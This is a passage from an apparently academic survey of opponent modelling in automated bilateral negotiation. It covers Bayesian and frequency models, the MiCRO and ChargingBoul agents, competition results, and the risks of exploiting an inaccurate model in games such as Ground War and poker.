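The applicant wants a high salary, many days at home and a late start. Under one hypothesis, salary matters most to the applicant, followed by days at home and then the starting month, and under the other the order is reversed. The opening offer gives the applicant the best value on every issue, so it is worth 1 under both hypotheses and doesn't help distinguish them. The next offer moves the start from March to February. It is worth 0.92 to the applicant if salary matters most and 0.75 if the starting month does, while the schedule predicts 0.95. With σ = 0.1, this single concession moves the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of the salary-first hypothesis.

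The odds depend heavily on σ. The same offer gives odds of only 1.6 to 1 with σ = 0.2, but about 2,400 to 1 with σ = 0.05. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that an agent that is too sure of its partner's tactics may learn the wrong preferences.

This happens if the applicant stops conceding. Suppose salary does come first, and the applicant repeats the February offer every round. Under the schedule, the offers should still lose 0.05 per round.

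| Round | Value the schedule expects | Odds after this round (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 7 to 1 for salary |
| 3 | 0.85 | 28 to 1 for salary |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4 to 1 for salary |
| 6 | 0.70 | 2.3 to 1 for starting month |
| 7 | 0.65 | 49 to 1 for starting month |

The agent assumes that an offer made in round 7 must be fairly bad for the applicant, so it looks for preferences that would make the offer bad. The longer the applicant insists on a high salary, the more certain the agent becomes that the applicant cares about something else. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that if an agent's probabilities stay spread out, it could conclude that it is learning nothing and hold out for a better offer. That check would not catch this error, because the agent is confident for most of the session.

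The model was designed for short negotiations, in which the parties typically make between 5 and 30 moves. Under its schedule, the partner's offers are worth nothing to the partner after 20 rounds.

### The first tests of the Bayesian model

Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent uses its estimate of what the partner wants to search among offers that are equally good for itself, and sends the one with the highest expected utility for the partner. It lowers its target by a fixed step only when it can't find an offer that would please the partner more.

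In one test by Hindriks and Tykhonov, a dealer and a buyer negotiated over four issues with 30 values each, which makes 810,000 possible agreements. The buyer always used a strategy called Trade-Off, which picks offers that resemble the other side's, so only the dealer's strategy varied.

| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Trade-Off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
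| ABMP, which considers only its own utility | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Both sides did much better with the Bayesian dealer than with ABMP. In another test, ABMP conceded almost evenly on every issue instead of trading unimportant issues for important ones. Compared with Trade-Off, the dealer gained 0.05 and the buyer lost 0.01. Trade-Off has information about which values are similar but treats every issue as equally important to the partner, so learning the weights probably explains part of the dealer's gain. However, the test compared whole strategies rather than opponent models alone, and it used only one type of buyer, which made concessions as the Bayesian model requires.

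The number of hypotheses soon becomes unmanageable as issues are added. With n issues and m possible shapes for each, there are n! × mⁿ combinations. Ten shapes per issue give 12 million combinations for five issues and about 36 million billion for ten. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore developed a scalable version that learns the weight and shape for each issue separately, using its current estimates for the others. With ten possible weights and ten shapes per issue, ten issues need only 200 hypotheses.

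They tested this version on a labour dispute with ten issues and about seven million possible agreements. The Bayesian agents still reached a better agreement than the others, but their offers along the way were no closer to Pareto efficiency than Trade-Off's. Without prior knowledge of the issues, the Bayesian agent sometimes made an offer that was worse for both sides than an earlier one.

### Predicting how far the partner will go

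An agent that can forecast its partner's final offer can use that forecast to limit its own concessions. If the applicant will eventually propose a contract worth 0.52 to the employer, the employer can wait and accept it, so it has no reason to propose a contract worth less than that to itself.

One way to make the forecast is to fit a curve to the offers so far. Let t be the share of the time that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. The employer can assume that the applicant's offers are worth

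v(t) = v₀ + D × t^k

to the employer. Here v₀ is the value of the opening offer, D is the total improvement by the deadline, and k describes the timing. A partner with k = 1 concedes steadily, and a partner with a large k waits until the end.

Suppose the opening offer was worth 0.20. The offers have improved on it by 0.02 a quarter of the way through the negotiation and by 0.08 halfway through. Doubling the time has quadrupled the improvement, so k = 2. Then D = 0.08 / 0.5² = 0.32, and the forecast for the final offer is 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52.

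The forecast depends heavily on small differences between early offers. If the first improvement had been 0.01 instead of 0.02, k would be 3 and the forecast 0.84. If it had been 0.03, the forecast would be 0.41. Overestimating the final offer is riskier than underestimating it. An employer that expects 0.84 and holds out for it will get no deal if the applicant stops at 0.52, whereas one that expects 0.41 loses at most 0.11. The employer should therefore set its limit somewhat below the forecast, unless it would lose little by walking away.

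Later offers may show that the pace has changed. On the original curve, the improvement should reach 0.18 with a quarter of the time left. If it has reached only 0.10, a curve through the two most recent points gives a final offer of about 0.32. Forgetting the early points helps here because they describe a pace that the applicant has abandoned. But the curve depends only on time, so the employer can't use it to tell whether the applicant slowed down because the employer had stopped conceding. If so, a small concession might get the offers moving again.

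Some partners reveal almost nothing until it is too late to use the information. A party following a Boulware strategy holds firm and concedes only near the deadline. With k = 10, such a partner has made 0.1 per cent of its total concession halfway through and 35 per cent when a tenth of the time remains. For most of the session, the employer can't distinguish this partner from one who will never concede.

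### Swapping one component at a time

An agent that predicts its partner's preferences well can still get poor results because it concedes too quickly. The final score doesn't show which part of the agent caused the problem, a difficulty that also arose in the Diplomacy competitions. *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations* describes how Hendrikx and colleagues at Delft University of Technology addressed this by dividing negotiating programs into three components. One chooses the range of possible offers, one models the opponent, and one decides when to accept. They rebuilt entrants from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition this way and checked that the rebuilt programs behaved and performed like the originals. Researchers could then replace the opponent model without changing the other two components.

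Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues used this method in 17,920 matches in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*. They had reason to doubt the value of opponent models, because the top three agents in the 2010 and 2011 competitions did not use one. Their test agent faced eight opponents in seven scenarios and conceded over time at one of four speeds. At each turn it collected offers that were about equally good for itself and used the opponent model to pick the one that looked best for the partner.

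The researchers also included an agent with perfect knowledge of the partner's preferences, to show how much a model could help at best, and an agent with no model. They ran all the matches with a three-minute deadline, and again under rules that didn't count computing time.

| Opponent model | Utility with three-minute deadline | Rounds per match with deadline | Utility when computing time is free |
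|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 7,220 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 7,218 | 0.7196 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 7,004 | 0.7111 |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 4,745 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 7,352 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 4,836 | 0.7124 |

With the deadline, the best frequency model raised the agent's utility by 0.0135, or about 2 per cent. Perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences raised it by only 0.0160, so counting offers captured 84 per cent of the possible gain, and a more sophisticated model could have added very little. Such a model might add more if the agent also used the estimate to decide how far to concede, which this one didn't.

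The last column helps explain why the scalable model of Hindriks and Tykhonov did worse than no model at all. The model was slow and left time for only about two thirds as many rounds before the deadline. Without the deadline, it beat having no model, so it had learned something useful. But it still did worse than the frequency models, which speed can't explain. Baarslag and colleagues attribute this to the stronger assumptions that Bayesian models make about how the partner concedes. Smith, a slow frequency model, went from a mediocre result with the deadline to the best result of all the learned models without it.

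The averages combine very different results against different opponents. HardHeaded's model gained 0.0515 against an agent called Gahboninho and 0.0388 against IAMcrazyHaggler, and these two opponents account for 84 per cent of its total gain. It gained less than 0.01 against each of the other six. The results of Caen and colleagues' poker network were similarly uneven.

IAMcrazyHaggler makes random offers from among those it values highly, so it doesn't follow a concession schedule. Using either of the two Bayesian models gave slightly worse results against it than using no model. A frequency model estimates that IAMcrazyHaggler values everything it has offered about equally, which Baarslag and colleagues point out is correct.

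The scalable Bayesian model had its worst result, a loss of 0.0535, against an opponent that works through every possible agreement from its favourite downwards. In a scenario with many possible agreements, this opponent concedes in tiny steps, and the model presumably wrongly treats the opponent's slow progress as a change in what it is giving up, as in the example of the stubborn applicant. Excluding this opponent, the model had a small average gain.

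One of the opponents was HardHeaded, the competition agent whose frequency model did so well. The test agent gained nothing by using that model against it. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that HardHeaded was already finding offers that suited both sides, so the test agent had little left to find. Some of the small differences in these results must be noise. Against one fast-conceding opponent, a frequency model gained 0.0036 and perfect knowledge only 0.0022, even though no model's estimate can be more accurate than perfect knowledge.

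Opponent models helped most in large scenarios. The average gain from perfect knowledge was 0.001 in the three smallest, which had between 27 and 384 possible agreements, and 0.041 in the largest, a travel plan with 188,160. If there are only 27 possible agreements, few of them will be equally good for the agent, so it has little use for a model to help it choose between them. Gains were also higher where most possible agreements were far from Pareto efficient. The travel scenario has both features, and with only seven scenarios it's hard to tell how much each contributes.

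With the deadline, the agent gained more utility using IAMhaggler's model than using no model, but its agreements were slightly further from Pareto efficiency. A model can apparently help an agent get a larger share without helping the two parties find the best deals.

### ChargingBoul

Competition agents have since combined preference models with estimates of how the partner concedes. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that came second in the 2022 competition, where each pair of agents negotiated 50 times in a row. ChargingBoul could therefore apply what it saw at the end of one negotiation to the next, which helped with partners that revealed nothing until the end.

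ChargingBoul models its partner's preferences by counting the values in the partner's offers. It updates this model after every offer, which makes the model dynamic within a negotiation. Its description of the partner's concession behaviour is static during a negotiation and changes only afterwards.

To find out when the partner began to vary its offers, ChargingBoul splits the offers it received into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more different offers, it adds 1 to an index and repeats the test on that half. An index of 5 means that the variety kept increasing through five successive halvings, the last of which leaves only the final 3 per cent of the negotiation. ChargingBoul classifies such a partner as a Boulware. For other partners, it runs a similar test on how good the offers were for ChargingBoul, and classifies the partner as a Conceder if the offers kept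 improving and a Hardliner if they didn't.

ChargingBoul's own target starts at 1 and falls to a minimum m, which is normally 0.5:

target = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E))

By default E is 0.1, which makes ChargingBoul a late conceder with k = 10. Against a Boulware partner, it sets E to match the index from the previous negotiation:

E = 0.2 × 2^(5 − index)

With a tenth of the time left, ChargingBoul's target is 0.70 if the index was 5, 0.83 if it was 6, and 0.94 if it was 7. It holds out longer if the partner conceded later last time. Shymanski wanted to keep either side from gaining an unfair advantage by waiting. But two agents using this rule could push each other to concede later and later, leaving less time to find a deal.

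Near the deadline, ChargingBoul lowers its minimum to 0.3 against a Boulware partner. If the best offer it has received is worth more than that, and its preference model estimates the partner's utility from that offer at below 0.6, it proposes the offer back to the partner. The 0.6 limit keeps it from rewarding partners who demand far more than they give. A Hardliner gets no extra concession. Shymanski argues that a Hardliner depends on other agents giving in, so over a tournament a failed negotiation hurts it more than it hurts ChargingBoul. That may be true in a tournament, but failure would matter more to a seller with only one possible buyer.

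ChargingBoul picks its ordinary offers at random from a range around its target, so it does not use its preference model in the way the Delft researchers tested. It does this partly to explore the possible agreements and partly to make its strategy harder to detect. A partner fitting a concession curve to these offers would have to find a very small early decline among the random variations.

In the 2022 competition, ChargingBoul finished 0.001 behind the winner, with an average utility of 0.724. One entrant had a bug that prevented most of its negotiations from reaching a deal, and when the organisers reran the tournament with the bug fixed, ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. In later tests by other researchers, it came tenth, with 0.62, in a comparison with well-known agents from earlier competitions and the research literature, but scored about 0.96 against a negotiator trained by reinforcement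 learning.

In the rerun, ChargingBoul still ranked first when the agents' learning mechanisms were removed, so its success may owe more to conceding late than to anything it learned about its partners. Shymanski proposes that future versions detect changes in a partner's behaviour during a negotiation and adjust their bidding immediately, which ChargingBoul cannot do.

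## Bargaining without an opponent model

ChargingBoul did well even with its memory switched off, so a good bargainer may need very little information about its partner. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, De Jonge (2022) tested MiCRO ("Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers"), a strategy that estimates nothing about the partner. ANAC is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, and "linear domains" are scenarios with weighted-sum utilities.

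Before the negotiation starts, MiCRO ranks every possible agreement from best to worst for itself. During the negotiation it keeps two counts. One, m, is the number of different offers it has made, and the other, n, is the number of different offers it has received. On each turn,

- if m ≤ n, it proposes the best agreement that it hasn't proposed yet;
- if m > n, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.

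The agent accepts an offer at least as good for it as the lowest-ranked offer it would then be willing to make. It never proposes or accepts anything worse for it than no deal.

### Six contracts

Suppose an employer and a job applicant both use MiCRO to negotiate only salary and the number of days worked from home. The employer cares more about days at home, and the applicant cares more about salary.

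| Contract | Utility for employer | Utility for applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000, 1 day | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50,000, 1 day | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 45,000, 2 days | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 50,000, 2 days | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 45,000, 3 days | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50,000, 3 days | 0 | 1.00 |

The employer goes first. Each side answers a new offer with a new offer, so both work down their own rankings one step at a time.

| Turn | Offer | Worth to the other side | The other side would accept |
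|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer: 45,000, 1 day | 0 | 1.00 or more |
| 2 | Applicant: 50,000, 3 days | 0 | 0.70 or more |
| 3 | Employer: 50,000, 1 day | 0.70 | 0.85 or more |
| 4 | Applicant: 50,000, 2 days | 0.35 | 0.65 or more |
| 5 | Employer: 45,000, 2 days | 0.15 | 0.70 or more |
| 6 | Applicant: 50,000, 1 day | 0.70 | 0.35 or more |

The employer accepts on turn 6. The applicant had turned down the same contract on turn 3 because it still had a better one to propose. They settle on a higher salary in exchange for fewer days at home, which suits them both, although neither estimated what the other wanted.

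If the applicant had repeated its first offer every time, the employer would have proposed its two favourite contracts and then repeated them until the deadline, whereas an employer on a fixed concession schedule would have kept conceding.

MiCRO's next move therefore depends on what its partner has done, as it would with a dynamic model, but MiCRO does not model the partner. After five turns, the employer knows that it has received two different offers. It cannot tell from that number whether the applicant prefers more money or another day at home, or whether a new offer will come next turn.

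An older strategy, a negotiation version of Tit-for-Tat, also responds to the partner without modeling its preferences. It tries to match the size of the partner's last concession. MiCRO ignores size because an agent can't see how much utility its partner gives up. It counts a new offer as a concession even when the offer is worse for MiCRO than the partner's previous one, since the partner may still have given something up.

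### Against the competition's best agents

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the leading agents from four years of the competition, with a three-minute deadline. Every agent negotiated with every other agent and with a copy of itself. The table gives average utilities, first with the games between copies and then without them.

| Year of opponents | Scenarios | MiCRO | Best opponent | MiCRO, no copies | Best opponent, no copies |
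|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
| 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

MiCRO tied for first place with AgentGG in the 2019 test, and with AgentLG in the 2012 test when games between copies of the same agent were excluded. Its leads in the other tests are small, and a good part of them comes from its games against itself. In the 2018 test, it averaged 0.745 against its own copy, and excluding games between copies reduces its lead over the runner-up, Beta One, from 0.013 to 0.005.

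Some of the opponents had also been built for other kinds of negotiation. The 2018 agents were designed for negotiations between more than two parties, and the 2019 agents for a contest in which they knew only part of their own preferences. But the 2012 and 2013 agents were designed for this kind of negotiation, and MiCRO did at least as well against them.

Averages count every opponent equally, including ones that nobody would choose after seeing the results. De Jonge therefore also treated the scores as a game in which each player picks an agent to negotiate on their behalf. In all four tests, it is an equilibrium for both players to pick MiCRO. In the 2018 test, for example, MiCRO earned 0.745 against itself, while Beta One earned 0.686 against it and the other two agents earned 0.56 or less, so neither player would gain by switching. Both players picking Beta One was also an equilibrium,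 but it earned them only 0.708 each. These results show that a player facing MiCRO has no reason to switch from MiCRO to any of the three or four rivals tested. Because bargaining isn't zero-sum, the equilibrium guarantees nothing about how MiCRO would do against an agent that wasn't tested.

MiCRO makes small concessions, but it has no model to update and gets through its list quickly. In a scenario with 390,625 possible agreements, two copies always reached a deal within 80 seconds.

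### Where MiCRO stops

A bargainer that only counts offers risks giving away too much to a partner with plenty of offers to spare. How much MiCRO concedes depends on where the two sides' rankings first overlap. In the example, the two sides have no contract in common among their top two, but they share one among their top three, 50,000 with one day at home. De Jonge calls the utilities at this point the "balance values" and proved that MiCRO never agrees to less than its balance value if its partner is consistent. A consistent partner that has rejected an offer tries to get it back before settling for something worse.

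Whether this is a good place to stop depends on the scenario. A common standard is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. In the example, the parties reached this solution, with a product of 0.49. De Jonge checked the 35 scenarios used in 2012 and 2013. In 29 of them, both balance values were within 0.1 of the Nash solution, and in 20 they were within 0.05.

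The reason is a kind of symmetry in the competition's scenarios. Suppose the best compromise is twentieth on both the employer's list and the applicant's. Two MiCRO agents will reach it together. If it is twentieth for the employer but two hundredth for the applicant, the applicant can make 199 offers that it likes better, and the employer has to answer each with a step down its own list. They will probably agree well before the applicant reaches the compromise, on a contract that is worse for the employer. De Jonge saw no obvious reason why the scenarios should be so symmetrical.

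De Jonge's conclusion is about the scenarios. If a strategy with no opponent model can match the best agents there, earlier successes in the same scenarios are weak evidence that modelling made those agents good. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling "an essential aspect of automated negotiation" and did not intend MiCRO for practical use or for bargaining with people. MiCRO is a benchmark with which any new agent tested on these scenarios should at least be compared.

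### When everyone adapts

According to De Jonge, most of the competition's successful agents assume that the partner follows a fixed concession schedule. They predict how far it will concede and refuse to settle for less, like the employer who waits for the applicant's predicted final offer. If the assumption and the prediction are both right, no strategy can do better against that partner.

Problems arise when the partner is also making forecasts. Suppose two agents are dividing something worth 1. A stubborn agent follows the simplest fixed schedule, demanding 0.8 throughout. An adaptive agent works out the most that its partner will offer and takes it. Assume that two adaptive agents split evenly. The table gives the payoff of the agent on the left.

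| | Partner is stubborn | Partner is adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Adapting is the best response to a stubborn partner, since 0.2 is better than nothing. But if everyone adapts, a single stubborn agent earns 0.8 where the others earn 0.5. More agents will then turn stubborn, until they meet each other so often that it no longer pays. With a share s of stubborn agents, the two kinds do equally well when

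0.8(1 − s) = 0.2s + 0.5(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.6. Everybody then earns 0.32 on average, well below the 0.5 they had when all of them adapted, and 36 per cent of negotiations pair two stubborn agents and fail.

The adaptive agent in the table already predicts its partner perfectly, so better forecasts wouldn't help. Perfect prediction makes the agent exploitable because its partner can choose how to behave, knowing that the agent will predict that behavior and adapt to it.

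An adaptive agent can protect itself by refusing any offer below a fixed floor, whatever it predicts. If every adaptive agent refuses anything under 0.4, the stubborn agent gets nothing from them and would do better to adapt. The drawback is that an adaptive agent that meets a stubborn partner now gets 0 instead of 0.2. The floor is also hard to set. A floor of 0.4 is reasonable here because the whole is worth 1 and both sides value it alike, but in a real negotiation the right floor depends on the partner's utility function, which the agent doesn't know. MiCRO doesn't have to choose a floor because its balance value serves as one. That value is determined by the two rankings, and in a symmetrical scenario it happens to be about right.

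### Learning from one negotiation to the next

An agent that meets the same partner many times can learn from more than a single series of offers. The 2022 league, in which ChargingBoul came second, gave agents that chance. In *Learning in automated negotiation*, a Leiden University thesis, Renting (2025) reran the league's 19 agents through 427,500 negotiations. Each of a pair's 50 meetings used a new, randomly generated scenario, so an agent could reuse what it had learned about a partner's habits but not about its preferences. Eleven agents kept records between meetings, while MiCRO, another entrant, kept none.

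The top four agents all had a memory. Agents with a memory averaged about 0.67, and those without averaged about 0.62. This difference is weak evidence for the effect of memory itself, because people who build one may also write better agents in other ways. Renting therefore ran the league again and erased every agent's records after each negotiation.

| Agent | What it carries over | Rank with records | Rank without |
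|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam109Agent | How lenient to be with each partner | 3 | 17 |
| SuperAgent | Average value of past offers at each stage | 4 | 2 |
| AgentFO2 | Past results, used to set a minimum target | 9 | 5 |
| MiCRO | Nothing | 10 | 14 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | Whether a hard line has worked | 17 | 19 |

DreamTeam109Agent gained the most. It begins by accepting only the best few per cent of possible agreements, and widens that range for any partner with whom it has been doing poorly. Tjaronchery10Agent similarly holds firm for three meetings and then softens if that has failed, but it gained little. SmartAgent, which also has a memory, fell from eighth place to last when it could use it. In a longer run of 1,000 meetings per pair, AgentFO2 got steadily worse with experience.

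Erasing the records is an imperfect test. DreamTeam109Agent starts out strict because it is designed to relax later, so without its records it keeps opening behaviour that was meant to be temporary. Renting notes that this dependence may explain some of its fall to 17th. MiCRO behaved the same way in both runs, and rose from 14th to 10th because partners with a memory became better at reaching deals.

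MiCRO looks much stronger when the league is treated as a choice of agents. Compare it with ChargingBoul, which came first in the rerun:

| | Against ChargingBoul | Against MiCRO |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.764 |
| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.820 |

MiCRO is the better choice whichever of the two the partner uses. Of the 19 agents, only MiCRO (0.820 each) and SuperAgent (0.767 each) formed an equilibrium with their own copies.

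Renting suggests that MiCRO came only tenth because it fails to exploit weaker agents or to reach agreements with them. The individual scores suggest that the problem was mostly missed agreements. Nearly two thirds of MiCRO's deficit to ChargingBoul comes from four opponents that finished below MiCRO: ProcrastinAgent, BIUagent, PinarAgent and SmartAgent. Against ProcrastinAgent, MiCRO averaged 0.104 and its opponent 0.085, so they can rarely have made a deal. Against some of the softest agents, MiCRO did nearly as well as ChargingBoul or better. If an opponent offers nothing new until the last moment, MiCRO offers nothing new either, and by then there is no time to work down a list of up to 10,000 possible agreements. ChargingBoul lowers its demands as the deadline approaches, so it reaches agreement in more of these negotiations. Overall, it reached agreement in 89 per cent of its sessions,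 compared with 71 per cent for MiCRO.

A user who expects to meet all 19 agents equally often should therefore prefer ChargingBoul, and one who expects partners to have chosen their agents carefully should prefer MiCRO. Renting also worked out which agent would have won in every possible smaller group of these agents, more than half a million groups. ChargingBoul won 68 per cent of the groups that included it, and every agent, even SmartAgent, won some. Two of the propositions accompanying *Learning in Automated Negotiation* are that no single negotiation strategy is dominant and that the best performance requires reasoning about the types of opponent. The first follows readily from these results. The second is harder to reconcile with MiCRO's equilibrium, although an agent that could recognise ProcrastinAgent and treat it differently would certainly have improved on MiCRO's average.

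### Three or more parties

With several partners, it is less clear what counts as a reply. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) considered comparing MiCRO's own count of offers with the highest, average or lowest count among its partners. They chose the lowest because two agents following the highest count would keep conceding in response to each other while a third conceded nothing, and might end up with a contract that suited only the third.

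The rule needed one change because it could stall a negotiation. Suppose B has made one offer fewer than A and C, so A and C are both waiting for B. A repeats an old offer, and B accepts because it prefers that offer to the new one it was about to make. C rejects A's offer and repeats one of its own. Nobody has proposed anything new, and the same thing can happen on every later round. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting an acceptance as an offer, since B has conceded just as much by accepting.

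They tested the new version in three-party negotiations against the competition winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018. MiCRO averaged 0.814, AgreeableAgent2018 0.805, PonPoko 0.796 and Atlas3 0.758. MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may be due to chance. Three MiCROs negotiating together were in equilibrium, scoring 0.837 each, and so were three PonPokos, scoring 0.746 each.

Mixed groups did worse. When two MiCROs met one PonPoko, the MiCROs averaged 0.631 and PonPoko 0.615, and any of the other three agents would have done better in place of the second MiCRO. PonPoko was the toughest of the four agents and had the lowest rate of agreement. Following the lowest count protects MiCRO from exploitation, but presumably also lets one slow partner hold up everyone else.

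### Harder tests

Using less symmetrical scenarios may not be enough to make tests of opponent modelling fairer. Renting found that the random scenarios of 2022 were somewhat less balanced than the older ones. He measured balance by how close two MiCRO agents come to the agreement with the highest total utility, and in about a third of the scenarios they still reached it exactly. When he sorted the scenarios by balance, all the agents did worse in the least balanced third, but their ranking hardly changed. If symmetry were the main reason for MiCRO's results, its performance should have dropped more in those scenarios than that of agents with an opponent model.

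De Jonge recommends Diplomacy or the competition's 2014 scenarios, which had around 10³⁰ possible agreements and utilities that were not simple sums. MiCRO can't start negotiating in scenarios that large because it must first rank every possible agreement. To show that modelling helps, agents with an opponent model would have to beat an agent that searches just as well without one, so MiCRO's failure alone would not be enough.

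Scenarios also differ in how far a typical agreement is from being Pareto efficient. Renting argues that estimates of the partner's preferences matter most where this distance is large, and the Delft researchers likewise found that perfect knowledge of those preferences helped more in such scenarios. Raw scores don't measure this benefit, because scenarios with widely scattered agreements also have more agreements that are good for both sides. The 2022 agents averaged 0.777 where the distance was largest and 0.516 where it was smallest.

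An agent's tournament results depend as much on its partners as on the scenario. Forecasting does well against agents that follow fixed schedules, while stubbornness does well against forecasters. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, read MiCRO's success as a sign that the classic scenarios are too simple, and made the market around each negotiation harder instead. In their simulated freight market, nine kinds of agent bargain over prices with several partners at once, and a matching procedure then decides which deals go ahead. An agent trained only on isolated negotiations found a match in 62 per cent of markets, but in only 16 per cent when customers became scarce and it had to compete for them. A version trained against rivals stayed above 91 per cent.

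MiCRO was not among the nine, and it would have done poorly, because each side has only six turns and the smallest possible concession would barely change the price. But when only the price is negotiable, a preference model has little to estimate. A proper test of such a model would need contracts with several issues, rivals for the same partner, and too few turns for either side to find the good trades by working down a list of offers.

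## Acting on a model that may be wrong

The adaptive bargainer that settled for 0.2 had predicted its stubborn partner correctly, but most opponent models are partly wrong. The harm from an error depends on how the agent uses the prediction.

### Honest mistakes in Ground War

Goodman and Lucas measured that disadvantage in Ground War, the game for which they wrote their attack-and-defence rule. Each side starts with a force of 100 at one of eight to ten positions on a random map and tries to occupy the others. Two programs played the game, one using tree search and the other an evolutionary planner. Tree search simulates many sequences of moves, simulating more often those that have scored well so far. The evolutionary planner keeps a single plan of up to four actions, changes it at random, and keeps each change that improves the simulated score. Without an explicit opponent model, both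 simulate a rival that does nothing.

In one experiment, the real rival attacked only at odds of 10:1. Goodman and Lucas gave the planners models with attack thresholds from 1:1 to 10:1 and ten defence settings, and ran 2,000 games for each of the 100 combinations. The defence setting made no clear difference. The evolutionary planner gained from a model only if the model's attack threshold was 9:1 or 10:1. With any lower threshold, the planner would have done better to assume that the rival did nothing. Tree search gained from every model, including those with a threshold of 1:1.

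They then ran two tournaments, one for each planner, with 500 games between each pair of players. The players were six rule-based players and seven versions of the planner. The table shows average win rates separately against the rule-based players and against the planner versions. Each version's games against itself count as a 50 per cent win rate.

| Planner and its model of the rival | Against rule-based players | Against planners | Overall |
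|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary, rival does nothing | 59.3% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Evolutionary, rival attacks at 10:1 | 58.6% | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| Evolutionary, rival moves at random | 51.4% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Tree search, rival does nothing | 54.7% | 52.3% | 53.4% |
| Tree search, rival attacks at 10:1 | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Tree search, rival also uses tree search | 53.0% | 55.9% | 54.5% |

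The evolutionary planner did best overall without an explicit model, although the 10:1 rule raised its win rate from 53.2 to 57.0 per cent against the player the rule described. Tree search did best overall when it assumed that its rival planned the same way. The 10:1 rule helped tree search against rule-based players, which at least resembled the model, but lowered its win rate by more than five percentage points against other planners.

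Using a model also roughly doubled the computing time per decision, from 0.8 milliseconds for the evolutionary planner and 1.6 for tree search. The rule takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond to choose a move. The extra time comes from the simulation, which recalculates the game whenever a player acts, and the simulated rival never acts without a model. Every version ran 50 simulations per decision, so the versions with a model had about twice as much time. Given equal time, the versions without a model could have run about 100 simulations, and their results would probably have looked even better.

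Goodman and Lucas suspected that the evolutionary planner suffers more than tree search because it relies on predictions further into the future. It spends as much effort on the fourth action of its plan as on the first, whereas tree search spends most of its effort on the next action. Plan length explains only part of the difference, however. When they shortened the evolutionary plan to one action, models with thresholds between 4 and 8 no longer did clear harm, but performance still dropped steeply as the model became less accurate.

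Poker programs have a similar problem when they calculate a best response to a slightly inaccurate model. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modeled seven poker programs from the frequencies of their actions, typically over 5 million hands, and computed a response to each. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who always folds loses 750. The response to A60, a very weak program, won 2,170 from A60 but lost to each of the other seven opponents by 305 to 701. All six responses to other programs lost to A60, while a near-equilibrium strategy beat A60 by 93.

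Even a small difference between the model and the opponent substantially reduced winnings. Two of the programs came from the same solving method and differed only in how long it had run. The response to the first program won 106 from it, but the response to the second won only 75 from the first.

### When the rival is setting a trap

So far the model has been wrong by accident. In the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, the rival misleads the learner on purpose.

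In matching pennies, suppose the matcher predicts that its rival will show heads 70 per cent of the time. Showing heads every time gains 0.4 per round if the prediction is right and loses 1 per round if the rival has switched to tails. Let c be the probability that the model is right. Tossing a coin earns zero in either case, so showing heads is better only if

0.4c − (1 − c) > 0

which means that c must be above 1/1.4, or about 0.71. For a predicted frequency of p, the break-even probability is 1/(2p). The matcher needs to be only 56 per cent sure of a model that predicts 90 per cent heads, but 91 per cent sure of one that predicts 55 per cent.

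A more cautious strategy of showing heads only 75% of the time halves both the potential gain and the potential loss, so the break-even probability is still 0.71.

The calculation assumes that if the model is wrong, the rival is hostile. If the rival would instead be a careless player who shows heads 40 per cent of the time, the matcher would risk losing only 0.2 per round on average, and a one-in-three chance that the model is right would be enough to justify acting on it. The same prediction can therefore be worth acting on against a beginner but too risky against an expert.

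More observations don't rule out a trap either. After a thousand rounds, the matcher knows very accurately how often the rival has shown heads, but a rival who is setting a trap would have produced the same record.

The rival loses points while setting the trap only if the matcher is already exploiting the pattern. Suppose the rival shows heads in 35 of the first 50 rounds and then always shows tails. A matcher that follows the full tally will keep showing heads for another 20 rounds, until the tally is level, and lose 20 points. If it showed heads from the start, it won about 20 points in the first 50 rounds and comes out even. If it cautiously tossed a coin for 30 rounds before acting on the pattern, it won only about 8, so the rival comes out about 12 points ahead. A matcher that remembered only the last ten moves would respond to the switch after about three rounds, but the rival would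 then need no more than ten moves to mislead it again.

### Putting a limit on the loss

One remedy is to decide in advance how much to risk. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) defines a strategy as ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. The agent then picks the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against its model. With ε = 0.2, the matcher can show heads 60 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.08 per round if the model is right.

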